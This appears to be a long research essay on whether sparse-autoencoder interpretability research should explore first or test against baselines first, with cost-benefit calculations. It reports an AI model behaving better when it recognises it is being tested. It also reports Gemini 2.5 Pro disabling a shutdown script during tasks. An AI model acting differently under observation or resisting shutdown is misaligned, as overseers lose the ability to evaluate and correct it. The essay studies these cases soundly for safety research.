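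The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success can't show that SAEs were necessary. An SAE should help most when the auditor has the model but not its training data, or when the goal emerged in training without any document that mentions it. The blind teams faced neither situation. The experiment was also small, with one model and four teams, and the teams differed in skill as well as in access.

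Someone who ran a small audit like this in 2023, say on a labelled dataset with a planted pattern, might well have found the same result, that the SAE works and so does a search that takes fewer resources. That would have been more encouraging than any result the detection tests could offer. A team that gave up on SAEs after they lost at detection and steering would have been mostly right about those two uses, but would have had no evidence for or against using them in audits.

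## The arguments for exploring first and for testing first

Defenders of exploring first usually begin by arguing that a new method tends to lose to established ones at first, so a team that tests it early may drop something that only needed more work. Even one of the skeptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* accepted part of this, writing that work that is far from useful can still become useful by slowly growing more powerful, and that it is hard to be very confident that a new field won't work.

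### New methods and early defeats

Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, gives a historical argument for exploring first in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He helped build AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simple methods, so he is not a partisan of SAEs. He has watched several areas of AI move from obscurity to the center of the field. People once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. This has left him "really shy about dismissing anything out of hand".

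A list like this leaves out dismissed methods that never succeeded, so it can't show how often patience works. It also supports testing first, because neural networks won over many doubters when one of them beat older methods by a wide margin in a shared test, the 2012 ImageNet competition for recognizing images. A young method with real promise can gain from a public comparison, as long as people keep repeating it.

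Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher, applies the argument to SAEs. People now tell him that SAEs don't work, which he calls "an overcorrection" in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. He admits that SAEs did not help his own research and that they explain only about 80% of the variance in activations. But he sees plenty left to try. An SAE could use earlier tokens to decide which latents to activate, or learn to choose them by reinforcement learning. The theory that concepts are directions may also be slightly wrong, and SAEs might start working once someone finds a better theory. He thinks the readable latents that Heap and colleagues got from random networks mostly show that automatic descriptions are still bad, but these should improve as language models do.

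These are reasons to keep working on SAEs, but not to skip comparisons. If SAEs trailed the baselines because the method was immature, the gap should close as the recipe improves. For detection, the gap barely changed, since the eight SAE designs that Kantamneni and colleagues compared did not differ significantly. For steering, scores rose a good deal once Arad and colleagues chose latents by their effect on the output. Immaturity was therefore a better excuse for steering than for detection, and nobody could have known this without running both tests more than once.

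A better argument for exploring first is that small SAEs take little compute to train, so a team risks little by trying out the method before comparing it with anything. The argument weakens as the compute required grows. DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection took more than a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. But even the small SAEs of 2023 took little compute to test, as well as to explore.

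### Discoveries nobody planned

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which DeepMind's team published in December 2025. The team asks researchers to start from an account of how their work will help, and to prefer work that pays off within about ten years. Ngo thinks such reasoning steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had developed their theories.

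Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks increments can succeed should lean towards them. As the exchange went on, Ngo explained that he wanted more work of a scientific type, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and less of an engineering type. Shah pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes a great deal that most people would call science. The two mainly disagree about whether piecemeal work can make AI safe, and only indirectly about how to do interpretability. (Ngo counts mechanistic interpretability as one of only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him.)

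Ngo is right that nobody could have foreseen what mechanics would be good for, but Newton could and did check his law of gravitation against the orbit of the Moon. Comparing an SAE with a linear probe is much more like that check than like forecasting how the work will change the world. Similarly, DeepMind's team writes that accounts of eventual benefit matter less to researchers who simply want to understand networks, but that these researchers still need to validate their ideas on objective tasks.

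David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, answered the DeepMind team with the story of Galileo in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). In Bau's telling, Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass in 1609, built his own within days and soon raised its magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been working on the great questions of his time for years. Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and edited the post.

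The order of events in Galileo's story favors testing first. Before he looked at Jupiter, he had shown that his telescope revealed ships hours before anyone could see them by eye. That was a downstream task with a baseline, and anyone who doubted the result could check it by waiting for the ships to arrive. This gave people some reason to trust the telescope when it showed things nobody could visit. Most SAE researchers in 2023 and 2024 began exploring without first running a comparable test.

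If breakthroughs are hard to foresee, failures should be too. One commenter on the DeepMind essay, who had left interpretability out of a list of safety problems in 2021, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Other readers mostly disagreed. SAEs did badly at detecting known concepts but fairly well at finding unknown ones, and a general doubt about interpretability is not enough to predict that difference.

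### Long bets

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's 2024 paper on scaling SAEs, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after the DeepMind essay. He defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, though he says it might not be possible. "The point of doing research is to make big bets with big payoffs", he writes, and he thinks this payoff is hard to beat.

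He gives two reasons for seeking understanding even when cruder methods bring quicker results. The first is an analogy with debugging software. A programmer can add print statements and learn a little from each run, or open a debugger and see at once that several assumptions were wrong. The second is that future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones. A fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, but someone who knows why it works can better predict when it will fail.

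Gao's essay is a weaker defense of what happened in 2024 than its title suggests. He calls open-ended exploration "immensely valuable", but in the same sentence he says that good feedback is essential for the health of a field. He just wants a different kind of feedback. One of his proposed tests goes like this:

1. Write an explanation of when each latent or neuron activates.
2. Use only the explanations to predict the activations on new text.
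3. Put the predicted activations into the model in place of the real ones.
4. Measure how much worse the model performs.

He reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics anyone can think of, so researchers have to use weaker metrics. This is the best evidence that tests can come too early. If every method scores zero, researchers can't use the test to see which one is getting better.

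The DeepMind team thinks that people should judge even ambitious work by what it achieves on tasks. The history of SAEs suggests that the right test depends on the claim. Gao's procedure would have been less likely to mislead than the readability scores of 2023, because a network with random weights has no performance to preserve. It should also penalize a description like "mentions of living rooms" for a latent that does not activate on the phrase in French. But it would not have shown someone who needed a detector that a linear probe works better. On the tasks that researchers skipped in 2024, existing methods scored well above zero, so the problem Gao describes did not apply.

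### Two weeks, then a check

DeepMind's team takes the case for testing furthest. Its admission of "significant tactical errors" is narrower than it sounds, because the error was to measure progress in 2024 by reconstruction and sparsity when it could have used tasks. The team does not say that it was wrong to start on SAEs, and it still recommends projects driven by curiosity, under these conditions:

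1. Start in a setting that is likely to turn up something important, such as real cases of a model behaving deceptively.
2. Explore freely for a period fixed in advance. DeepMind aims for two weeks, and suggests stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is.
3. At the end, look for a task that shows the finding is real, and state it in words that don't depend on interpretability. The researchers may pick the task afterwards to suit what they found.
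4. If they can't find one, they should move on, or set a second deadline and extend only once.

Nanda gave the reason for the deadline in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the essay came out. He said that most research directions lead nowhere, so a researcher needs something that makes the bad ones fail quickly.

If the rule had been applied literally to SAEs, Conjecture's team would have had to give up within about a month, because in December 2022 it could not tell whether its SAEs had found anything in a real language model. The two papers of 2023 might then never have followed. The DeepMind team partly allows for this by saying that the deadline should be longer where feedback is slow, as when people develop new architectures.

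Anthropic's October 2023 paper would arguably have met the DeepMind team's standard. The team accepts a check as simple as predicting the effect of a change to the model, and Anthropic's researchers correctly predicted what the model would write if they turned up a latent.

The essay has a stricter rule that fits SAEs better. It treats comparison with baselines as crucial for projects that contribute a method rather than an understanding of some phenomenon. SAEs are a method, and the Arabic latent mattered as evidence that they work, not for what it showed about Arabic text. By this standard, the October 2023 paper was a good end to a period of exploration, and the next step should have been a comparison with other methods.

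### Simple methods before complex ones

The DeepMind team also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first, and to develop new ones only when those fail. Its main example comes from tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behavior dropped to 0% in these tests, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic built a steering direction for "this is a test" from contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

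In 2024, DeepMind's researchers would "certainly have predicted" that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier, but the best method was a direction made from a single pair of prompts. This is one case, and it involves a concept that people had already named, where SAEs usually do worse than other methods. The DeepMind team also considers it possible, but doubtful, that the direction contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behavior rather than revealed it.

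In another case, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down while it was solving math problems. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they told it in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it complied every time, so they didn't need to look inside the model.

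SAEs might have benefited in 2023 from being developed only for tasks where simpler methods had failed. Linear probes already detected concepts well, and steering directions from a few labelled examples already worked, so neither task needed a new method. But there were few good ways to discover concepts that nobody had thought of. A team following this rule would have started with discovery, two years before Peng and colleagues argued that SAEs should be used for it.

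### Tasks as a final check only

Lindsey works differently, according to the same essay by DeepMind's team. His five-person team picks an interesting question or behavior and tries things until it understands what is happening. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

One of the projects he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal. They then noticed that the direction along which activations varied most seemed to measure how much the model was acting as the Assistant. This gave them something to test, such as whether keeping activations high along that direction makes a model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team accepts that the project might have failed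 if the researchers had started by looking for a task.

DeepMind's explanation is that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgment and is among the first to look inside new frontier models, where there is a lot to find. It doubts that most of its readers are in that position. Anthropic's SAE researchers were in that position in 2024, which makes their months of exploring without a fixed task easier to defend. But Lindsey's practice still ends with a check. Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet was the natural place for such a check, and Casper complained that it had no comparison with a rival method.

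DeepMind's team makes a larger concession in reply to the worry that aggressive deadlines sacrifice breakthroughs. Basic science may have "heavier tails", meaning that a few projects account for most of the value. If 99 of 100 exploratory projects produce nothing and the other is worth 500, exploratory projects are worth 5 on average, which is more than focused projects worth 3 each. The team says that this "might be true", that its members disagree about how much weight to give it, and that some fraction of the field should do exploratory work.

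Heavy-tailed payoffs are a reason to make many attempts, and stopping failed projects early leaves time for more. Deadlines do harm only if the project worth 500 looks like the other 99 when time runs out. The team replies that people decide at the deadline whether to stop, and can continue if they still have ideas or see progress. The team expects curiosity-driven work to be over-represented anyway, because many researchers enjoy it most. This is an impression, and the team finds it hard to say how crowded ambitious work is.

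### When the task becomes the target

Downstream tasks can also mislead researchers because, according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. The DeepMind team recommends that researchers regularly look for ways their task could diverge from what they care about, and change the task when it does, but the team does not say how researchers would notice the divergence in time.

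*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post by yogesh, takes the worry further. It argues that interpretability research can be judged by what it teaches about how a model works or by whether it improves a practical metric, and that people who try to use both standards end up using only the second, because an improved metric is much easier to show. Researchers who look inside a model do extra work and then have to compete with people who skipped it. In yogesh's view, the projects that survive are those that beat the simple baselines, whether or not they taught anyone anything.

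This is a fair warning against letting tasks direct day-to-day research, and it is close to Lindsey's reason for keeping them until the end. His team could have adjusted its steering direction until Claude misbehaved more, and the 8% would then have meant nothing. The warning is a much weaker argument against an occasional comparison. SAE research in 2024 was already targeting reconstruction, which was less connected to anything people wanted than spam detection is. Researchers could also make it harder to optimize for any single task by using several and holding some out while they develop the method.

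### A field without agreed standards

Many people excuse the missing comparisons by saying that interpretability was preparadigmatic. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" for the shared methods, problems and standards of a mature science. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* applies his view that, before a field has a paradigm, research is little more than gathering facts, mostly at random.

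The strongest form of this defense came from Anthropic in March 2024, in Olah and Jermyn's *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They point out that scientists in a mature field know which hypotheses are plausible and can look for one number that separates them. A gravitational wave experiment, for example, can test general relativity against a specific rival. But a physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out the right one, because nobody knew about nuclear physics, and no measurement comparing the listed sources would have revealed what was missing. Olah and Jermyn conclude that researchers in a young field should look closely at detailed observations and be suspicious of summary numbers.

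Anthropic's researchers tried a different sparsity penalty for SAEs, called tanh regularization, and the summary statistics looked promising. They did not realize the statistics were misleading until they inspected the latents.

Olah and Jermyn criticize papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to something important and then measure it very rigorously. This is a good argument against internal metrics, and a fair description of the competition over reconstruction error that took up much of 2024. The criticism applies less to downstream tasks, because people can tell whether a message is spam without a theory of features. Two people who disagree about what a feature is can still run an SAE and a linear probe on the same messages and count each method's mistakes.

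Olah and Jermyn could reply that counting mistakes on spam doesn't show whether the SAE found the model's own concepts. But their standard for observations needs a baseline too. They trust what they call the signal of structure, a pattern that is too complex to be noise and could only have come from the thing under study. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells meet this standard, since no flaw in a microscope would produce anything like them. Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a network's answer, fail it because most of their structure comes from the picture rather than the network.

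An SAE trained on a language model has the same problem, since its latents might be readable because text is readable. Anthropic ran the control with random weights on its one-layer model in 2023. By Olah and Jermyn's standard, anyone who relied on readable latents in larger models also needed to run that control, and Heap and colleagues did so in 2025. Olah and Jermyn also say that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research", which is another reason to want a comparison.

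Baselines are more necessary when a field lacks agreed standards. In a mature field, readers know roughly what a good score is. But someone who read in 2024 that an SAE latent had an AUC of 0.9 could not tell whether that was impressive unless the paper also gave a baseline's score.

Potts also argues that benchmarks help outsiders get heard. Without them, he thinks, a field follows fashion, and popular groups get attention whatever they do. With them, an outsider with a strange idea can get a hearing by doing well on a test that everyone accepts. He agrees with Olah and Jermyn that benchmarks can tempt people to polish old ideas, but he doesn't think a company like Anthropic has to choose between exploring and testing. A small academic team built AxBench in a few months with little money, so Anthropic could make new benchmarks as often as its ideas changed.

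Some researchers deny that mechanistic interpretability is preparadigmatic. According to *Mech interp is not pre paradigmatic*, the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience, including the ideas that networks represent things and that many neurons can share a representation. A reader asked its author what difference it would make to a typical researcher whether the field was preparadigmatic, and the author was not sure that the question was "very action-relevant". If that is right, researchers can't justify skipping a test by calling the field preparadigmatic.

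### Working on a method and relying on it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means choosing to work on it. He thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, but could reasonably pursue one that has solved fewer if it is making faster progress. Otherwise no new theory could get started. His example was Dalton's atomic theory, which in its early years interested chemists more for its promise than for its achievements.

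Potts reasons similarly about safety. If his own livelihood depended on judging how risky a model was, he would rely on massive adversarial testing of its behavior, and he would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability. In Laudan's terms, he accepts behavioral tests and pursues interpretability. The argument for exploring sparse autoencoders first is also an argument for pursuing them, so the fact that they lost to linear probes does not refute it.

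But Laudan's standard for pursuit is the rate of progress, which has to be measured. Suppose that linear probes score 0.95 on a detection task. An SAE that scores 0.80, 0.86 and 0.90 in successive years is well worth pursuing even though it loses every time, and it is a much better prospect than an SAE that scores 0.90 every year. Telling the two apart takes repeated comparisons. One of the skeptics of 2023 had asked for a task on which performance improved over time. SAEs did make fast progress in 2024, but it was on reconstruction, which is a problem only for people who have already decided to use SAEs.

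In 2024, some researchers also went beyond pursuit. Training a larger dictionary to see what would happen was pursuit, but treating latents as the model's concepts, or teaching newcomers that SAEs were the way to do interpretability, was much closer to acceptance. In 2025, Marks was surprised at how many people had hoped for a complete list of features, which suggests that this attitude was common.

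### One researcher and the whole field

What is reasonable for one researcher may be unreasonable for a whole field. Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, showed this with a simple model in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990). Suppose that thirty researchers can work on method A or method B, that at most one of the methods can succeed, and that extra people help less and less. If $n$ of them work on A, let the chance that the field succeeds be

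$$P(n)=0.5\,(1-e^{-n/5})+0.2\,(1-e^{-(30-n)/5})$$

The numbers are invented, but the example has the same structure as Kitcher's. Method A is more promising, since its chance of success can rise to 50% and B's only to 20%. If each researcher picks the method more likely to work, all thirty choose A, and the field succeeds with a probability of about 50%. The field does better if seventeen work on A and thirteen on B, which raises the probability to about 67%.

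This supports people who kept working on SAEs after the bad results of 2025, and several people in the debate already think this way. One critic of Gao's goal doubted that anyone could reach it but still wanted some of the field to work on ambitious projects. Another commenter was glad that OpenAI and DeepMind were taking complementary approaches. The DeepMind team addresses its advice to the marginal researcher, the next person deciding what to work on, and doesn't want everyone to follow it.

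For the same reason, the model counts against how many researchers worked on SAEs in 2024. Even if SAEs were the best single bet, it would not follow that so much of the field should have made it. Potts said publicly in August 2024 that the rapid convergence on SAEs seemed premature to him. Kitcher thought ambition could help spread people out, because a researcher on a less crowded method has a better chance of getting the credit. DeepMind's team now gives similar advice, saying it is much easier to have a big impact by working on reasoning models than on SAEs. But in 2024, social influence drew people toward SAEs. Garriga-Alonso attributes much of SAEs' popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of enthusiastic young people he was mentoring.

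Someone also has to do the comparisons. The more the field crowded into SAEs, the less it would have given up by assigning a few people to test them. If all thirty researchers in the example are working on A and three of them leave to run tests, the chance of success falls by only about 0.1 percentage points. With seventeen on A, losing three would lower it by about 1.4 points.

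## What an early test was worth: a calculation

The case for exploring or testing first depends on how likely SAEs were to work, how much effort it would take to find out by exploring, and how often a quick test would give the wrong answer. Nobody knew these quantities in 2023, but a short calculation shows which of them matter most.

### Two plans

Suppose that a new method is either very valuable or worth nothing. Write

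- $p$ for the chance that it is very valuable, and $V$ for its value if so
- $C$ for the cost of exploring it in full
- $c$ for the cost of a test
- $s$ for the chance that a good method passes the test, and $f$ for the chance that a poor one does
- $D$ for the value lost if the test delays a good method

A team that explores without testing pays $C$ for certain and gets $V$ with probability $p$, so its plan is worth $pV-C$.

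A team that tests first pays $c$. With probability $ps$ the method is good and passes, and the team then pays $C$ and gets $V-D$. With probability $(1-p)f$ the method is poor but passes anyway, and the team pays $C$ for nothing. If the method fails, the team stops. This plan is worth

$$ps(V-D-C)-(1-p)fC-c$$

Subtracting the first value from the second shows that testing first wins when

$$C\,(1-ps-(1-p)f)\;>\;c+p(1-s)V+psD$$

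The left side multiplies the resources needed for exploring by the chance that the method fails the test, which gives the team's average saving. The right side adds up the resources needed for the test, the value of good methods that the team wrongly drops, and the loss from delay.

For example, if $p=0.1$, $V=100$, $s=0.5$, $f=0.2$, $c=0.5$ and $D=0$, the method passes with probability 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23. These inputs are illustrative, as are all others in the calculations below that don't come from a named forecast.

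| Cost of exploring in full | Value of exploring without a test | Value of testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3.12 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 15 | −5 | 1.05 |

The team's beliefs about the method are the same in all three rows, but the better plan changes between the first and the second.

### Why a larger commitment reverses the answer

In this example, failing the test is fairly weak evidence against a method, because half of all good methods fail it. A failure lowers the chance that the method is good from 10% to 0.05/0.77, or about 6.5%. Exploring after a failure is therefore worth about 6.5 − $C$.

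If $C$ is 6, exploring is still worth slightly more than zero after a failed test, so a sensible team would carry on whatever the result. The 0.5 it spent on the test would be wasted. If $C$ is 9, exploring after a failure would lose about 2.5, so the team should stop. The test fails 77% of the time, so avoiding that loss is worth about 1.9 on average, well above the 0.5 spent on the test. Testing first and exploring without a test are equally good when $C$ is about 7.1.

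$C$ includes only future spending. A team that has already spent a lot on a method should ignore that money and compare the cost of the next stage with its likely return. The SAEs of 2023 needed very little compute, while Gemma Scope needed a great deal. Someone whose opinion of SAEs never changed could therefore reasonably explore them without a test at the start but want one before paying for the largest dictionaries.

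Estimates of the work needed for a test in 2023 ran from about 3 to 12.5 person-months. If $c=0.5$ stands for the upper figure, one unit is 25 person-months, and $C=9$ is 225 person-months, or thirty people working for seven and a half months. The break-even point is about six months of work for the same thirty people.

On that scale the prize is worth only about 200 person-years, but many people who work on AI safety would value it much more highly. With $V=1{,}000$, the break-even point rises from about 7 to about 66. A defender of exploring first can fairly say that when the prize is very large, failing a test that wrongly rejects half of all good methods is a bad reason to stop.

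Delay does harm only when the method is good and passes the test, which limits how much it matters. At $C=9$, exploring without a test becomes the better plan only if delay destroys more than about 29% of the method's value. A delay of one to four months would rarely destroy that much.

### The quality of the test

Wrong rejections are by far the largest term on the right side of the formula, so $s$ matters a great deal. This table gives the value of $C$ above which testing first beats exploring, with $V$, $f$, $c$ and $D$ as before:

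| Chance that the method is very valuable | $s=0.3$ | $s=0.5$ | $s=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | never | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 20% | 18.6 | 14.2 | 6.6 |

In the cell marked "never", testing first would beat exploring only once neither is worthwhile, so the best choice at that point is to do neither.

The columns show that people who are more optimistic about a method should wait longer to test it, and the rows show that a more reliable test is worth running sooner. If $s$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, testing first is better even at $C=6$, with a value of 5.94 against 4.

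For the detection test most people had in mind, $s$ was probably low, because even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe. Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that some future form of SAE might be useful even if current ones are not, so it could be reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious version. If Peng and colleagues are right that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, a discovery test would have had a higher $s$ than a detection test.

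A team can also run two different tests. In the example with $C=9$, suppose a team whose method fails the first test spends another 0.5 on a second one, with the same $s$ and $f$, and explores if the method passes. The value of the plan rises from 2.43 to about 3.02. This works only if the second test can fail for different reasons. After a test on detecting spam, a search for a planted pattern would be a better second test than detecting harmful requests, which would mostly repeat the first.

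Haste does the most harm through the other kind of error, passing a poor method, as Kantamneni and Engels's two-week sprint showed. Suppose that a hasty test costs only 0.1 but passes 40% of poor methods. At $C=9$ it is worth 1.21, barely more than exploring with no test, which is worth 1. A careful test that costs 1 and passes only 10% of poor methods is worth 2.74.

### Forecasts from the time

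The chance $p$ should come from what people believed before the results were in, but few of them wrote down a number. The closest thing to one comes from a spring 2024 discussion of *Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024), a research agenda for two years or more with SAEs as one of its core methods. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt worried that the post assumed SAEs work well, which he would have bet against. He gave ambitious interpretability of this kind about a 5% chance of full success before AI massively sped up the research, and perhaps 10% before AI made humans obsolete. He still called it a decent bet overall.

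At $C=6$, the better choice depends on which end of his range one takes. At 10%, exploring is worth 4 and testing first is worth 3.12, but at 5%, exploring is worth −1 and testing first is worth 0.71. It would have been hard for someone to tell whether their own opinion of SAEs was closer to 5% or 10%, and harder to defend one figure over the other.

His figures fit the formula only roughly. They cover any method that might reach full understanding, so the chance for SAEs alone should be lower. But he also saw some chance of smaller contributions along the way, and anyone who values those should use a higher $p$ with a smaller $V$. The figures also date from after Anthropic's October 2023 paper, so they may not reflect what someone would have estimated before it. Sharkey gave no probability, but wrote that most of his objectives felt within reach for a whole community of researchers. With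 $p=0.3$, the break-even point is about 22, and an optimist with that estimate would have been right, given their own beliefs, to go ahead without an early test.

Other forecasts from 2024 were of a different quantity, the chance that SAEs would pass a test. In May, Casper gave a 25% chance of SAEs being used to find and fix a harmful behavior from their training data. In his full wording, which Manifold reproduces, he added that SAEs would have to compete with simply screening the data, and that he didn't think they would. By October he was more hopeful, and gave a 60% chance that the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would fix such a behavior about as well as fine-tuning and unlearning methods could. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 63% chance that SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a downstream task within a year, which Casper thought was too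 low.

Someone could accept both these forecasts and Greenblatt's, but only by expecting the test to be easy. The chance of passing is $ps+(1-p)f$. If $p$ is 0.1 and the chance of passing is 0.6, then even if every good method passes,

$$f=\frac{0.6-0.1}{0.9}\approx 0.56$$

More than half of the methods that fall short of the big prize would also pass, so a pass would raise the chance of the prize only from 10% to about 17%. A pass rate that high is plausible for the Metaculus question, since a single win on any task by any team would have counted. Such a win would have been good news about SAEs as a tool but little evidence that they could lead to understanding a whole model.

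(Rohin Shah objected to Casper's October forecasts because they depended on what a company chose to put in one paper. If DeepMind's team got a good result on one item, he wrote, it would probably publish that alone.)

### Which step to try first

A related calculation applies to a project whose steps must all succeed. If the steps are independent and can be done in any order, their order affects only how long the team works before finding out that the project has failed, not the chance that it succeeds.

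Let step A take time $t_A$ and fail with probability $q_A$, and let step B take $t_B$ and fail with probability $q_B$. A team that starts with A reaches B only if A succeeds, so it spends on average

$$t_A+(1-q_A)\,t_B$$

If it starts with B, it spends $t_B+(1-q_B)\,t_A$. The first is smaller when $q_A t_B>q_B t_A$, which is the same as

$$\frac{q_A}{t_A}>\frac{q_B}{t_B}$$

So the team should start with the step that has the higher chance of failure per unit of time. The rule extends to longer lists, because swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't affect the expected time spent on the steps before or after them. Any list that breaks the rule has a neighbouring pair that the team could swap to save time.

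For example, suppose a team needs SAEs to work on a large model, which takes 12 months to try and has a 30% chance of failing. It also needs a practical task on which SAEs beat the alternatives, which takes 3 months to try and has a 60% chance of failing. Dividing the chance of failure by the number of months gives 2.5% per month for the large model and 20% for the practical task. If the team stops after a failure, starting with the large model takes 14.1 months on average, and starting with the practical task takes 7.8.

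A quick check that usually succeeds can still belong before a hard step, so this rule is not the same as "do the hardest part first". For example, a one-week check of the dataset that fails 10% of the time has a failure rate of about 40% per month, so it should come before both of the other steps.

Sharkey's agenda instead began with improving SAEs, which would take up to a year. The next step was to rebuild networks so that they compute directly with the features SAEs had found, and practical applications would start after about six months. Greenblatt suggested two checks that could have come earlier. One was to show on a downstream task that the basic building block works well enough. The other was to explain a tiny part of a realistic model so well that, if the same method covered the whole model, the result would perform like a model trained with more than 75% of the original compute.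 Sharkey agreed that these checks should interest people working on his agenda, but defended going ahead with imperfect methods in the meantime.

The rule doesn't show that Sharkey's order was wrong, because his steps were not independent. Nobody can rebuild a network out of features before finding them, and a poor SAE may fail a practical test that a better one would pass. The rule also assumes that each failure is final and becomes clear on a known date, but in research it can take a long time to distinguish a step that will never work from one that needs another month. Still, the steps were only partly dependent. Researchers could test a small SAE on a practical task straight away, and the risk that the result would not carry over to a larger SAE is part of what $s$ measures.

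### Testing while exploring

A team can also start exploring at once and run the test at the same time. Let $k$ be the share of the exploration budget that the team has spent when the result arrives. If the method fails, the team stops and loses $kC$. If it passes, the work continues without delay. Writing $P=ps+(1-p)f$ for the chance of passing, this plan is worth

$$psV-c-kC-P(1-k)C$$

With $C=9$ and $k=0.1$, testing in parallel is worth 1.74, compared with 1 for exploring without a test and 2.43 for testing first. The comparison with testing first assumes that delay does no harm. If $D$ is more than about 14, testing in parallel is the best of the three.

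The test is worth running only if the result arrives before the team has spent about a fifth of its budget. For thirty people working for seven and a half months, that is between six and seven weeks, which is close to the fastest estimate for the 2023 tests. A slower test could still be worth running in parallel if the expensive work came late. A team might spend four months on small dictionaries and improved training recipes, and schedule the largest training runs for after the result. By then it would have used more than half its time but perhaps only a tenth of its money.

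This plan is also worthwhile only if the team would act on a failure. At $C=9$, stopping after a failure saves a team that tests first about 1.9 on average, and the test uses 0.5. The test is therefore worth running only if the team would act on a failure at least about a quarter of the time. If the team tests in parallel, stopping saves only about 1.2, so the team would have to act on a failure at least 40% of the time.

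### What the formula leaves out

Even when a method turns out badly, researchers who explore it can gain skills, write tools that others reuse and learn unexpected things about language models. Sharkey made a version of this argument in his reply to Greenblatt, saying that using the best available method usually brings scientific benefit even when the method is imperfect. If full exploration brings a side benefit $B$ whether or not the method is good, the effect is the same as lowering $C$ by $B$. For example, if $C$ is 9 and $B$ is 3, $C$ is effectively 6, and exploring without a test is again the better choice.

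There is some evidence from other sciences that exploration makes research more productive. *Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how scientific labs allocate their resources, simulated what would have happened if the labs had not explored, and found that their output and citations would have fallen substantially. It concludes that exploring helped the labs decide where to put their resources. A comparison with baselines can also help with that decision, so the study supports gathering information more than it supports delaying tests.

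Crowding out has the opposite effect. $C$ should count what the thirty people working on SAEs would otherwise have achieved, which could be worth more or less than their salaries and computing bills. If the work they gave up was worth 3 more than those bills, $C$ rises from 6 to 9. Garriga-Alonso describes how quickly SAEs became a very popular topic, helped by Golden Gate Claude. This was a version of Anthropic's chatbot, released briefly, with the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. As in Kitcher's model, the field gives up more for each extra person on a crowded method.

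The formula also treats the field as one team with one budget. Suppose instead that ten equal teams share the cost of 9 and the prize of 100, and that any one of them can run the test and publish the result. The field gains 1.43 from the test, but the team that runs it pays the full 0.5 and gets only a tenth of the savings, about 0.19, so it loses by testing. Each team can therefore reasonably wait for another to run the test. Credit for publishing a useful comparison might make up the difference, or a funder might pay for the test. A company with a large share of the field's spending has more reason to pay for it.
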